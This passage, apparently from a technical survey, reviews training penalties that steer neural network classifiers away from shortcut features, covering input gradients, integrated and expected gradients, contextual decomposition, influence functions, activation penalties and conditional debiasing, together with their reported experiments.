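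where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the logits of the two classes, and $r$ is 1 inside the region that an expert marked as relevant. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to penalise only their difference. This difference is the two-class logit $z$ up to its sign, which the norm ignores. The penalty therefore has the same weight at every level of confidence. It is defined only for two classes.

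GradMask also leaves the norm unsquared. A squared penalty pushes the input gradient toward zero less strongly as the gradient shrinks, while an unsquared norm pushes with constant strength, so GradMask should push harder on small gradients than a squared penalty would.

Viviano and colleagues tested both penalties on 500 artificial images in which the network had to tell one cross from two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer in training, and its position was reversed in the validation images. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, which means the network followed the box every time. Both penalties prevented this, but training was unstable and neither reached the best possible score. On chest X-rays with a similar reversal, GradMask did better than the 2017 penalty.

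Papers don't always specify which output they differentiate. Ghitu and colleagues, for instance, write the 2017 penalty with a plain $\nabla_x f$. Reimplementing it with $f$ as a probability, a log probability or a logit would give quite different penalties.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with a planted ambiguity. In most experiments they set λ to 1,000, which made the cross-entropy and the penalty similar in size.

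Toy Color is a set of five-by-five images in which either the corners or the top row reveals the class. To show which rule a network used, every input whose gradient was at least 67% as large as the largest in its image was marked. Across 1,000 test images, nearly all the marked inputs were in the corners or the middle of the top row. Masking the corners moved the marked inputs to the top row once λ was large enough.

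Masks can also reduce the amount of data needed. When Ross and colleagues penalised everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all have different colours in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only four.

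**Iris-Cancer** combines two standard datasets. Each of its 100 examples has four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and either set helps to predict the label. Across 350 random splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test examples. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test examples, accuracy fell to 81%. After training with the penalty applied to the flower measurements, the network scored almost exactly the same with or without them. This is good evidence that the penalty changed which measurements the network relied on, because the test removes the inputs and doesn't depend on gradients.

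Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digit images with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$. Masking the squares raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same level the network reaches on ordinary digits.

Later tests of the penalty on Decoy MNIST have had mixed results. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), the 2017 penalty gave 98.8% test accuracy, the same as training without decoys, and also restored accuracy on a version with pictures of clothing. Ghitu and colleagues measured 63.9% accuracy without the penalty and 92.2% with it. Heo and colleagues used a harder version, where the decoy is as large as the digit and randomly swaps sides with it. The penalty raised average accuracy on that version from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%.

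Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), for example, puts a square in all four corners, whereas the original has one square in a random corner. Results labelled "Decoy MNIST" are therefore not always comparable. The original result seems to hold for small squares at known positions, and the penalty is clearly less effective when the decoy covers much of the image.

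### Searching for alternative models

The penalty needs a mask, and sometimes nobody knows which features are shortcuts. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find-another-explanation". It trains a first network without masks, marks the inputs with the largest gradients on each example, and trains a second network with those inputs masked. Each further round adds the inputs that the latest network used:

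$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[\text{input gradients of network } t\big]$$

Here $M_c$ marks every input whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest, where $c$ is usually 0.67. The search ends when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons.

On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to use and did no better than guessing. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first. They also had smaller gradients on the flower measurements, although no annotations marked these as misleading. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round was enough to restore ordinary accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started using the grey squares again. The procedure was less effective on newsgroup posts about atheism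 and Christianity. The most important words changed from round to round and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

The search fails if the first network already relies on every input. Ross gives an example with two inputs, in which one class lies in the top-right quadrant and the other in the bottom-left. Either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates the classes perfectly, but the network learned a diagonal one, which gives both inputs large gradients everywhere. The mask was therefore all ones after one round, and after that the procedure could only penalise every gradient equally.

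The remedy was to train the networks together and penalise similarity between their gradients:

$$\sum_{a} \mathcal{L}(\theta_a) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_a,\, \nabla_x f_b\big)$$

The squared cosine is zero when two gradients are perpendicular, so penalising it in the example with two inputs produced one vertical and one horizontal boundary. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) extended the example to eight inputs and four rules, each using its own pair of inputs and each sufficient to label the training data. Normally trained networks learned a blend of all four rules, while four networks trained together with the penalty came close to learning one rule each. The penalty used gradients of the logit because gradients of the probability can become too small for the computer to represent.

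Images caused new problems. Some pixels never vary in the training set, so networks can have enormous gradients with respect to them without losing accuracy. This makes the networks' gradients perpendicular without making the networks different in any useful way. Networks can also split the pixels between them, with one using every other pixel and a second using the rest. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez suggest first compressing the images into a few variables and comparing gradients with respect to those. Their method also requires choosing the number of networks in advance.

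In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) examined whether this variety helps when the data shift. They trained on the half of each dataset closest to the centre and tested on the outer half. Compared with networks that differed only in their random starting points, joint training raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.87 to 0.96 on another. On three more, the difference was at most 0.01.

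In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) also trained sets of models with a penalty for aligned input gradients, and they report better accuracy on shifted image data. They stress that generalising to shifted data requires information beyond ordinary training examples. Training a set of models this way can produce one that ignores the shortcut, but someone still has to identify which one it is.

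### Where the input gradient falls short

A mask over pixels can only mark shortcuts that have a location in the image. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a single pixel means little to a person, which makes gradients hard to interpret and masks hard to specify. A mask cannot single out the colour of a handwritten digit, for example, because the pixels that carry the colour also carry the digit's shape. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) describes a test in which a digit's colour reveals its class in training, and the colours are inverted at test time. An unpenalised network scored 0%. The gradient penalty did no better than the 10% expected from guessing, although it worked on Decoy MNIST in the same comparison. A penalty based on a different measure of importance reached 31%.

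The gradient can also be close to zero for a feature the network relies on, because it measures only the effect of small changes. Ross and colleagues point out that far from the decision boundary, a small change to any input may not change the output. For example, if a grey square has made a network certain of its answer, making the square slightly darker may change nothing, even though removing it would change the answer.

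Finally, the penalty acts only at the training examples, so the gradient can still change nearby. For each masked input, Ghitu and colleagues computed upper and lower limits that the gradient provably stays within when the masked region changes by a set amount. On Decoy MNIST, the average gap between these limits was about 500 after ordinary training and 4.4 with the 2017 penalty, so the penalty had flattened the function well beyond the training points. On skin images with similar decoys, the gap fell only from 6,700 to 5,800, and average accuracy rose only from 50% to 68%.

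These limits are loose, so the true gaps may be much smaller. But a variant by Ghitu and colleagues that penalises the gradient's variation throughout the neighbourhood reduced the gap to about 1 on both datasets and raised accuracy to 97% on the digits and 78% on the skin images.

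## Penalties built on other measures of input importance

An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but shortcut features often change by large amounts. A metal token, for example, is either present in the corner of an X-ray or absent. From 2019 on, several research groups kept the masked penalty of Ross and colleagues but replaced the gradient with another measure of importance.

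### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares an input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

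The features' scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. So if the output differs between $x$ and $x'$, at least one feature has a nonzero score.

The shortcut in the earlier example is always 0 or 1 and affects the output through $3x^2 - 2x^3$. Its gradient is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty misses it. At a point α between 0 and 1, the slope is $6\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The average slope from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, which is the shortcut's full effect on the output. A program approximates this average from a few points. For example, the slopes at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.54, 1.26, 1.5, 1.26 and 0.54, which average 1.02.

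Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to correct a classifier of toxic comments. The original classifier, trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Their penalty was $\lambda\sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$, where $I$ is the set of positions of identity terms in the comment and $a_i$ is the integrated-gradients score of word $i$. Training with this penalty changed the two probabilities to 0.141 and 0.144.

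The table compares the penalty with ordinary training and two simpler remedies. The F1 score combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. The last three columns are measured on artificial sentences, made by inserting each identity term into the same templates. Each gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate.

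| Training | F1, real comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One token in place of all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing the terms removes the bias completely but makes the classifier worse, perhaps because it also removes useful context. The penalty removed nearly all of the bias without lowering F1. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier also ignores identity terms used as insults.

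Each point on the line needs its own gradient computation, and training has to differentiate through all of them. Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with 10 points and 30 minutes with 50. Adding the penalty to an already trained classifier took less computation. Two passes through the data raised the AUC on the templates to 0.925, with an F1 of 0.720 on real comments.

### Expected gradients

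Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference. With a black reference, a penalty can't act on black pixels, whatever the network does with them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single reference by averaging over the training data $D$:

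$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

They estimate the average by drawing $k$ pairs of a reference and an α for each example. In their image experiments they used $k = 1$, which adds only one gradient computation to each training step, the same number as the plain gradient penalty.

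Suppose the shortcut is 0 in half of the training examples and 1 in the other half. At $x = 1$, references with the value 1 contribute nothing and references with the value 0 contribute 1 on average, so the expected gradient is 0.5. Single draws vary a lot. With a reference of 0, α = 0.5 gives 1.5 and α = 0.1 gives 0.54. Erion and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over many steps.

That is only partly true if the penalty squares the score. In this example, the square of the average is 0.25, but the average of the squared draws is 0.6. With $k = 1$, a squared penalty is a gradient penalty at random points between pairs of training examples, weighted by the squared distance between their feature values. This may be an advantage, because the plain gradient penalty acts only at the training examples.

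Erion and colleagues used expected gradients in penalties that need no masks. Each penalty encodes an assumption about how the attributions $\phi$ should relate to one another.

**Smoothness.** The penalty adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

$$\sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy random noise but cut accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty left clean accuracy at 92.5% but improved robustness only modestly, and the same penalty on plain gradients gave a similar gain. The researchers divided the attributions by their standard deviation before applying the penalty, because otherwise the network could have satisfied it by shrinking every attribution.

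**Related genes.** Here $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attribution over the dataset, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$ in a biological database. The penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

The task was to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, using data on 218 patients and 145 drugs. The penalty significantly improved predictions for new patients compared with the same network without it (p = 0.002). When the researchers replaced the real links with random ones, the improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.23), which is good evidence that the improvement came from the biological information. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant improvement.

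One penalty concentrates attribution on a few features by rewarding a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Scaling all attributions down doesn't change the coefficient. The penalty was tested on predicting ten-year survival from 118 variables with only 100 training patients. Over 200 repetitions, it produced more accurate and sparser networks than penalties on the weights or on plain gradients.

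None of these experiments involved a planted shortcut, so they show that expected gradients can carry useful prior knowledge, but not that they are better at suppressing a marked feature. Erion and colleagues also compared the measures on 18 benchmarks, which keep or remove features in order of their attributions and record the effect. When the order depended on the sign of the attribution, plain gradients did hardly better than random scores (0.096 against 0.033 on one benchmark, where expected gradients scored 3.731). When it depended only on size, plain gradients came much closer to expected gradients (0.838 against 0.906, with 0.593 for random scores). The benchmarks that use only size are probably the better guide here, because a squared penalty ignores signs.

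### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores a whole group of inputs at once, such as all the pixels of a coloured sticker. It splits the value of every unit in the network into β, the part due to the group, and γ, the rest. At the output, the logits are then

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

A linear layer acts on β and γ separately and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. The usual rule for a rectified unit, which outputs $\max(0, \cdot)$ of its input, is

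$$\beta' = \max(0, \beta), \qquad \gamma' = \max(0, \beta + \gamma) - \max(0, \beta)$$

For example, if β = 2 and γ = −0.5, the unit outputs 1.5, with 2 attributed to the group and −0.5 to the rest. The rule is less sensible for negative contributions. If β = −1 and γ = 3, the unit outputs 2 and the group scores 0, even though it lowered the output by 1.

*Interpretations are useful* turned this score into a penalty called CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation):

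$$\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta(x_{n,S}) - e_{n,S} \big\rVert_1$$

Here $S$ runs over the chosen groups of inputs, and $e_{n,S}$ is the score the user wants group $S$ to have, which is zero for a shortcut.

The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch. The CDEP team found the patches automatically by their colour and penalised the patches' importance scores. They trained only the last layers of a network that could already recognise everyday objects. Each result is an average over three runs.

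| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after discarding images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best. Discarding the patched images from training achieved half or more of CDEP's gain on images without patches, but left the AUC on all images unchanged. The poor result for the gradient penalty is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced the team to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. Networks trained with and without CDEP also used rulers as a shortcut, which nobody had marked and which appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones.

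For text, the team planted shortcuts in film reviews, trained a network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and then tested it on reviews without the planted link.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" inserted in every sentence | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" or "the", in 27% of sentences | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she", in about 2% of sentences | 64.2% | 78.0% |

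The last row covers only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns. The gains are large, but the only baseline is the unpenalised network. Without a network trained on the original reviews for comparison, it's unclear how much of the damage CDEP repaired. CDEP also did poorly in some later comparisons.

CDEP computes β and γ during the forward pass, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass. The team's own measurements on Decoy MNIST, with the whole network trainable, don't support their claim that this makes CDEP much more efficient than gradient-based penalties. One pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients. CDEP also used the most memory.

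Erion and colleagues reran the skin-lesion task with every layer trainable and found CDEP slower than both other penalties. They attribute CDEP's reported speed to freezing most of the network and computing part of the decomposition in advance. They agree that CDEP can be faster when only the last layers need training and there are few groups of inputs to score. Scoring each of $d$ inputs separately would take $d$ extra forward passes.

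### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if someone slightly altered one training example and trained it again. In 2021, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, based a penalty on this idea. The estimated effect of a change in the input $x$ on the parameters θ is

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Shao and colleagues replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix and add up the rest over the parameters, which gives each input $d$ the score

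$$q_d = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_d\, \partial \theta_j}$$

Without $H$, this no longer estimates the effect of retraining. It measures how much the next gradient step would change, summed over the parameters. The penalty multiplies $q_d$ by the input gradient $g_d$ that Ross and colleagues used, and squares the product at every masked input:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \big(A_{nd}\; q_{nd}\; g_{nd}\big)^2$$

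The mask $A$ may contain −1 for features that the model should use more. But the square in the printed formula removes the sign, so the formula would penalise those features too.

A linear model shows how the score behaves. Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both weights at 0.5, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. The score for the shortcut $x_2$ is then

$$q_2 = w_2(x_1 + x_2) + (f - y)$$

For $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, this gives $q_2 = 1$. The input gradient is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. For $x = (1, -1)$ and $y = 0$, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the model depends on $x_2$ just as much.

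Shao and colleagues' penalty takes one more level of differentiation than the plain gradient penalty. They say that their method considerably reduces the time needed to correct a classifier, but the saving is in passes through the data. On Decoy MNIST, test accuracy recovered in fewer passes than with the gradient penalty, although the whole run took 9 minutes instead of 7. If both runs had the same number of passes, each pass took about 29% longer, so the method saves time only when it needs fewer than about 78% as many passes as the gradient penalty.

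The researchers also tested two image tasks with real shortcuts. In one, a network that classified photographs as horses or dogs relied on source tags printed in the images. In the other, a network that identified diseased leaves often relied on the background. After training, they randomised either the masked region or everything outside it.

| Task and randomised part | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
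|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, masked region | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, masked region | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, everything else | 70% | 54% | 51% |

A network that ignores the masked region should classify accurately when that region is randomized and score close to 50% when everything else is. The influence penalty came closer to this on the leaves. On the horses and dogs, the network trained with it still reached 76% accuracy from the masked region alone, slightly more than with ordinary training, although the heat maps no longer highlighted the tags. The plain gradient penalty reduced reliance on the masked region more.

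### When the measures disagree

The table compares the scores for a shortcut $s$ in four very small models, where $c$ is a core feature. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero for both inputs. The last column shows how much the output falls when only $s$ is set to zero.

| Output and inputs | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Contextual decomposition | Effect of removing $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
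| $\min(1, s)$, with $s = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, s + c)$, with $s = c = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\max(0, s + c)$, with $s = 2$, $c = -3$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $5s + c$, with $s = 0$, $c = 1$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the unit is saturated because it has reached its maximum, so small changes to the input have no effect. A gradient penalty is zero here and does not change the weights. The same is true of the influence penalty, which includes the input gradient as a factor. If the next layer multiplies this unit by a weight $v$, the squared integrated-gradients penalty is $v^2$. Its derivative is $2v$, so training shrinks $v$.

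The case with two sufficient features is harder to judge because removing the shortcut changes nothing while the core feature is present, but the shortcut would decide the answer if the core feature were missing. Integrated gradients and contextual decomposition give the shortcut half the credit, so their penalties discourage the network from using it as a substitute. In the third row, contextual decomposition credits the shortcut with an output that the core feature cancels, so its penalty acts on something that has no effect on this example.

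The plain gradient does better than the other two measures in the last row. The shortcut is absent there, so the other two give it a score of zero, even though the network would respond strongly if it appeared. Expected gradients would usually detect this sensitivity too, because some of the reference inputs contain the shortcut.

A network can sometimes lower the penalized measure while still relying on the shortcut. Under a gradient penalty, a unit that detects the shortcut can saturate at every value the shortcut takes in training, which keeps the gradient small even though the output still depends on the shortcut. If the penalty measures importance relative to a black reference image, the network can still respond to black pixels, because they don't differ from the reference.

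How much the choice of importance measure matters depends on the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, *Interpretations are useful* reports 99.0% accuracy with the gradient penalty, 97.8% with expected gradients and 97.2% with CDEP, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training. On the digits whose colour indicates the class, only CDEP did better than guessing. Its penalty applied to single pixels, which carry only colour, so the network could still use groups of pixels, which carry shape. Expected gradients matched guessing only because the penalty made the network give the same answer every time.

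### Priors learned from information about the features

Sometimes nobody can say which features matter, but there is information about each one. For a gene, this might be how often it mutates or how many other genes it interacts with. In 2020, Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, trained a second network $G$ to predict each feature's importance from such information $M$, while a penalty pulled the main network's attributions $\Phi$ towards the predictions:

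$$\lambda \sum_{x} \big\lVert \Phi(\theta, x) - G(M) \big\rVert_1$$

Training alternates between the two networks and uses expected gradients as the attributions. When predicting a marker of Alzheimer's disease from 12,326 genes, the squared error fell from 0.78 to 0.67. It was 0.82 when random noise replaced the information about the genes. For a leukaemia drug, with data from 217 patients, the error fell from 0.938 to 0.786, but ordinary weight penalties alone reduced it to 0.838. The standard errors are between 0.06 and 0.15, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

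### Attribution methods for transformers

Transformers split an input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and use attention weights to mix information between them. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the tokens at each layer. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use a version for transformers called AttnLRP, and write the step through an attention layer as

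$$\Phi_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\,\Phi_j^{(l)}}{\sum_k A_{kj} + \epsilon}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight between tokens $i$ and $j$, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a token has relevance 1 and draws on two earlier tokens with weights 0.7 and 0.3, they receive about 0.7 and 0.3. The total stays almost the same from layer to layer.

One method fine-tunes image transformers on only 1,500 images, using a loss that penalises relevance outside automatically generated masks and rewards it inside. On a benchmark of rotated objects, it raised one model's accuracy from 40.3% to 52.2%, compared with 44.8% for the 2017 gradient penalty and 42.2% for GradMask. The methods also differ in their masks and in the rest of the loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attribution method.

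Elisha and colleagues compared four relevance methods in the same loss, but did not include the plain gradient. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, AttnLRP gave 27.8% accuracy and the others gave 25.9% to 26.9%. This lead is small given that the accuracy they report for the full method on the same model and dataset varies from 24.1% to 27.8% between experiments.

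In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) replace integrated gradients with a measure that is faster to compute, the gradient multiplied by the activations in the last layer of the language model RoBERTa. This uses the gradient only at the input itself, so saturation is a problem again. They have no masks and penalise the quarter of tokens with the largest attributions in each text, which could include genuine sentiment words.

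The models were trained on reviews and tested on tweets. Their F1 score was 0.244 lower on the tweets than on the reviews, compared with 0.261 lower when the tokens were chosen at random. Four established methods for handling new kinds of text had gaps between 0.238 and 0.264, so the penalty is competitive with them but not clearly better.

Some newer measures are too unreliable to use on every example. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) finds the important regions of an image by repeatedly querying a pretrained model. It applies its regulariser only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and whose important region is small enough. All other images contribute only the classification loss.

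None of these methods has yet replaced the plain gradient. Dembinsky and colleagues still use it as the default signal for attribution penalties in their November 2026 benchmark, which includes a vision transformer. They cite earlier work that found it modestly better than several alternatives. Ghitu and colleagues agree that standard attributions are a poor signal to optimise, but they respond by making the gradient more stable around each example. They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods.

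## Penalties on hidden layers and on concepts

A mask over the input can't single out a shortcut such as the colour of a digit, the brightness of a photograph or the tone of a text, but a hidden layer may represent it separately from the core features. Several groups have therefore moved the penalty from the input to the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Some of their methods still need masks, while others need only a value of the unwanted feature for each example, or a few examples that show it.

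### Activations at marked positions

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image, so each position in a hidden layer responds to a patch of the image around the same place. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, use this to penalise hidden activity over a marked region. Their targeted activation penalty (TAP) adds up the outputs of all the filters at each position of layer $l$, which gives a map $A^l$. It then shrinks the mask $M$ to the size of the map and penalises

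$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert D(M,l)\odot A^l\big\rVert_1$$

where $L$ is the number of penalised layers and $D(M,l)$ is the shrunken mask. The shrinking step first widens the marked region by one pixel on every side and then averages over blocks. For example, take a 4×4 image with one marked pixel, in the second row and second column. Widening marks the 3×3 block around it, and averaging down to 2×2 gives the four positions weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

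The activation penalty is related to the gradient penalty because a rectified unit that is off has a slope of zero, so small changes in the marked pixels can't pass through it. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising every activation whose patch contains a given pixel is enough to bring that pixel's input gradient to zero at that layer. In practice, they penalise fewer positions than the theorem requires, to avoid penalising too much of the image. After three layers of 3×3 filters, one pixel can affect seven positions along each axis, but their widened mask covers only three.

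TAP needs no second derivatives because the forward pass already computes the activations. The table gives training steps per second and memory in gigabytes for batches of 16 images.

| Network | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.1 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 9.7 | 1.7 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 4.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 38.5 / 2.5 | 12.5 / 3.2 | 7.3 / 4.0 | 36.7 / 2.5 |
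| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 / 4.4 | 3.0 / 9.2 | out of memory | 12.0 / 4.5 |

The time saved adds up when someone has to try many values of λ. Tuning a 237-layer network on knee X-rays took 4 hours of GPU time with TAP, 50 with the gradient penalty and 140 with the influence penalty, according to the extended version of the paper (2023).

Zhang and colleagues added a text tag to those knee X-rays that revealed the grade of osteoarthritis. Without a penalty, a ResNet-18 had an average error of 0.002 grades, which rose to 1.641 when they randomised the tags. With TAP, the error was 0.595 with the original tags and 0.607 with random ones, about the same as for a network trained on images without informative tags. With the gradient penalty, the error with random tags was 1.224.

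The gradient penalty's failure on VGG-16 is more informative, because the penalty itself worked as intended. Only 2% of the tag's area was among the quarter of the image with the largest input gradients. But the network still relied heavily on the tag. All of the tag's area was among the strongest activations in the last penalised layer, and randomising the tags raised the error from 0.275 to 1.167.

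Some of TAP's lead may come from tuning. In one chest X-ray experiment on DenseNet-121, the search set the gradient penalty's λ to 10⁻⁷, which had almost no effect. When the tags were swapped, the F1 score was 0.429 with the gradient penalty, 0.426 with no penalty and 0.945 with TAP. The search also used validation images with altered tags to set λ, so all three methods had some access to data in which the shortcut fails.

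A network can be active at a position without relying on it. When Zhang and colleagues showed tagged chest X-rays to a ResNet-18 trained on clean ones, 97% of the tag's area was among the strongest activations in the first of the four layers they examined, but only 6% in the last. The early layers respond to anything conspicuous, and the later ones can ignore it. TAP suppresses the response in every penalised layer, which is more than ignoring the tag requires and could do harm if the mask also covers core features.

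TAP was slightly worse than the gradient penalty on a shallow digit network (97.9% against 98.7% with random decoys). It also handled a vertical stripe less well than the tag. For DenseNet-121 on knee X-rays, the error still rose from 0.530 to 0.845 when the stripe's brightness no longer matched the grade. TAP can't act on a shortcut that has no position.

### Differences between the full and the masked image

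Viviano and colleagues avoid having to track where a shortcut appears in the hidden layers. Their activation difference penalty, ActDiff, runs the network on each image twice, once as it is and once with the background scrambled. The loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert o_l(\tilde{x})-o_l(x)\big\rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{x}=x\odot r+\mathrm{shuffle}(x)\odot(1-r)$$

Here $r$ is 1 inside the region an expert marked as relevant, and $o_l$ holds the values at layer $l$ before the activation function. If scrambling the background changes these values, the network is extracting information from the background, and the penalty is positive.

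Viviano and colleagues reshuffled the background pixels each time they fed the image to the network. Painting the background black would have introduced an artefact and changed the overall distribution of brightness. They applied the penalty near the end of an 18-layer network, after it had averaged over all positions. Like TAP, ActDiff needs no second derivatives, but it needs the extra forward pass.

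On artificial images of one or two crosses, ActDiff learned to count the crosses, while training was unstable with either gradient penalty. On chest X-rays, ActDiff helped when the shortcut reversed between training and testing, but hurt when there was no such shift.

The shuffle limits what the penalty can remove. It destroys shapes but keeps the average brightness and colour of the background, so a network that relies only on those averages would produce the same hidden values for both images and incur no penalty. Viviano and colleagues also note that shortcuts inside the marked region remain available, and that filters learned inside the region may respond to similar patterns outside it. The network could also reduce the distance by shrinking all values at the penalised layer and enlarging the weights that follow, unless something else in training prevents it.

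### Dependence given the true label

A statistical penalty can work without a mask if each training image comes with a value $B$ for the unwanted feature, such as the colour of an animal's fur. Earlier methods penalised any dependence between $B$ and the network's hidden representation $R$. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* that this also penalises a network that ignores the feature.

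Suppose the training set has 50 dogs, 40 of them light, and 50 cats, 40 of them dark. A perfect classifier that never uses fur colour will still output "dog" for 80% of the light animals and 20% of the dark ones. Its predictions depend on fur colour because the labels do. Among the dogs alone, it outputs "dog" whatever the colour. The better criterion is therefore independence given the true label $L$:

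$$R \perp B \mid L$$

Reimers and colleagues prove this for linear relations. Let a signal $S$ determine the label, $L=\zeta S$, and let the unwanted feature be $B=\alpha_1 S+\alpha_2 B^*$, where $B^*$ is independent of $S$. The best classifier outputs $\zeta S$. Its covariance with $B$ is $\zeta\alpha_1\mathrm{Var}(S)$, which is zero only if the data are unbiased ($\alpha_1=0$) or there is nothing to predict. Subtracting the part that the label explains leaves a covariance of zero. Penalizing dependence conditional on the label, unlike penalizing plain dependence, therefore doesn't push the network away from the best classifier.

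One measure of conditional dependence is the conditional mutual information, which is the amount that $B$ adds to our knowledge of $R$ once we know the label:

$$I(R;B\mid L)=\sum_{r,b,l}p(r,b,l)\,\log\frac{p(l)\,p(r,b,l)}{p(r,l)\,p(b,l)}$$

Reimers and colleagues estimate the probabilities from each batch by placing a smooth bump around every example. A second measure, the conditional Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), avoids estimating probabilities. It compares how similar the examples in a batch are in their representations with how similar they are in the unwanted feature:

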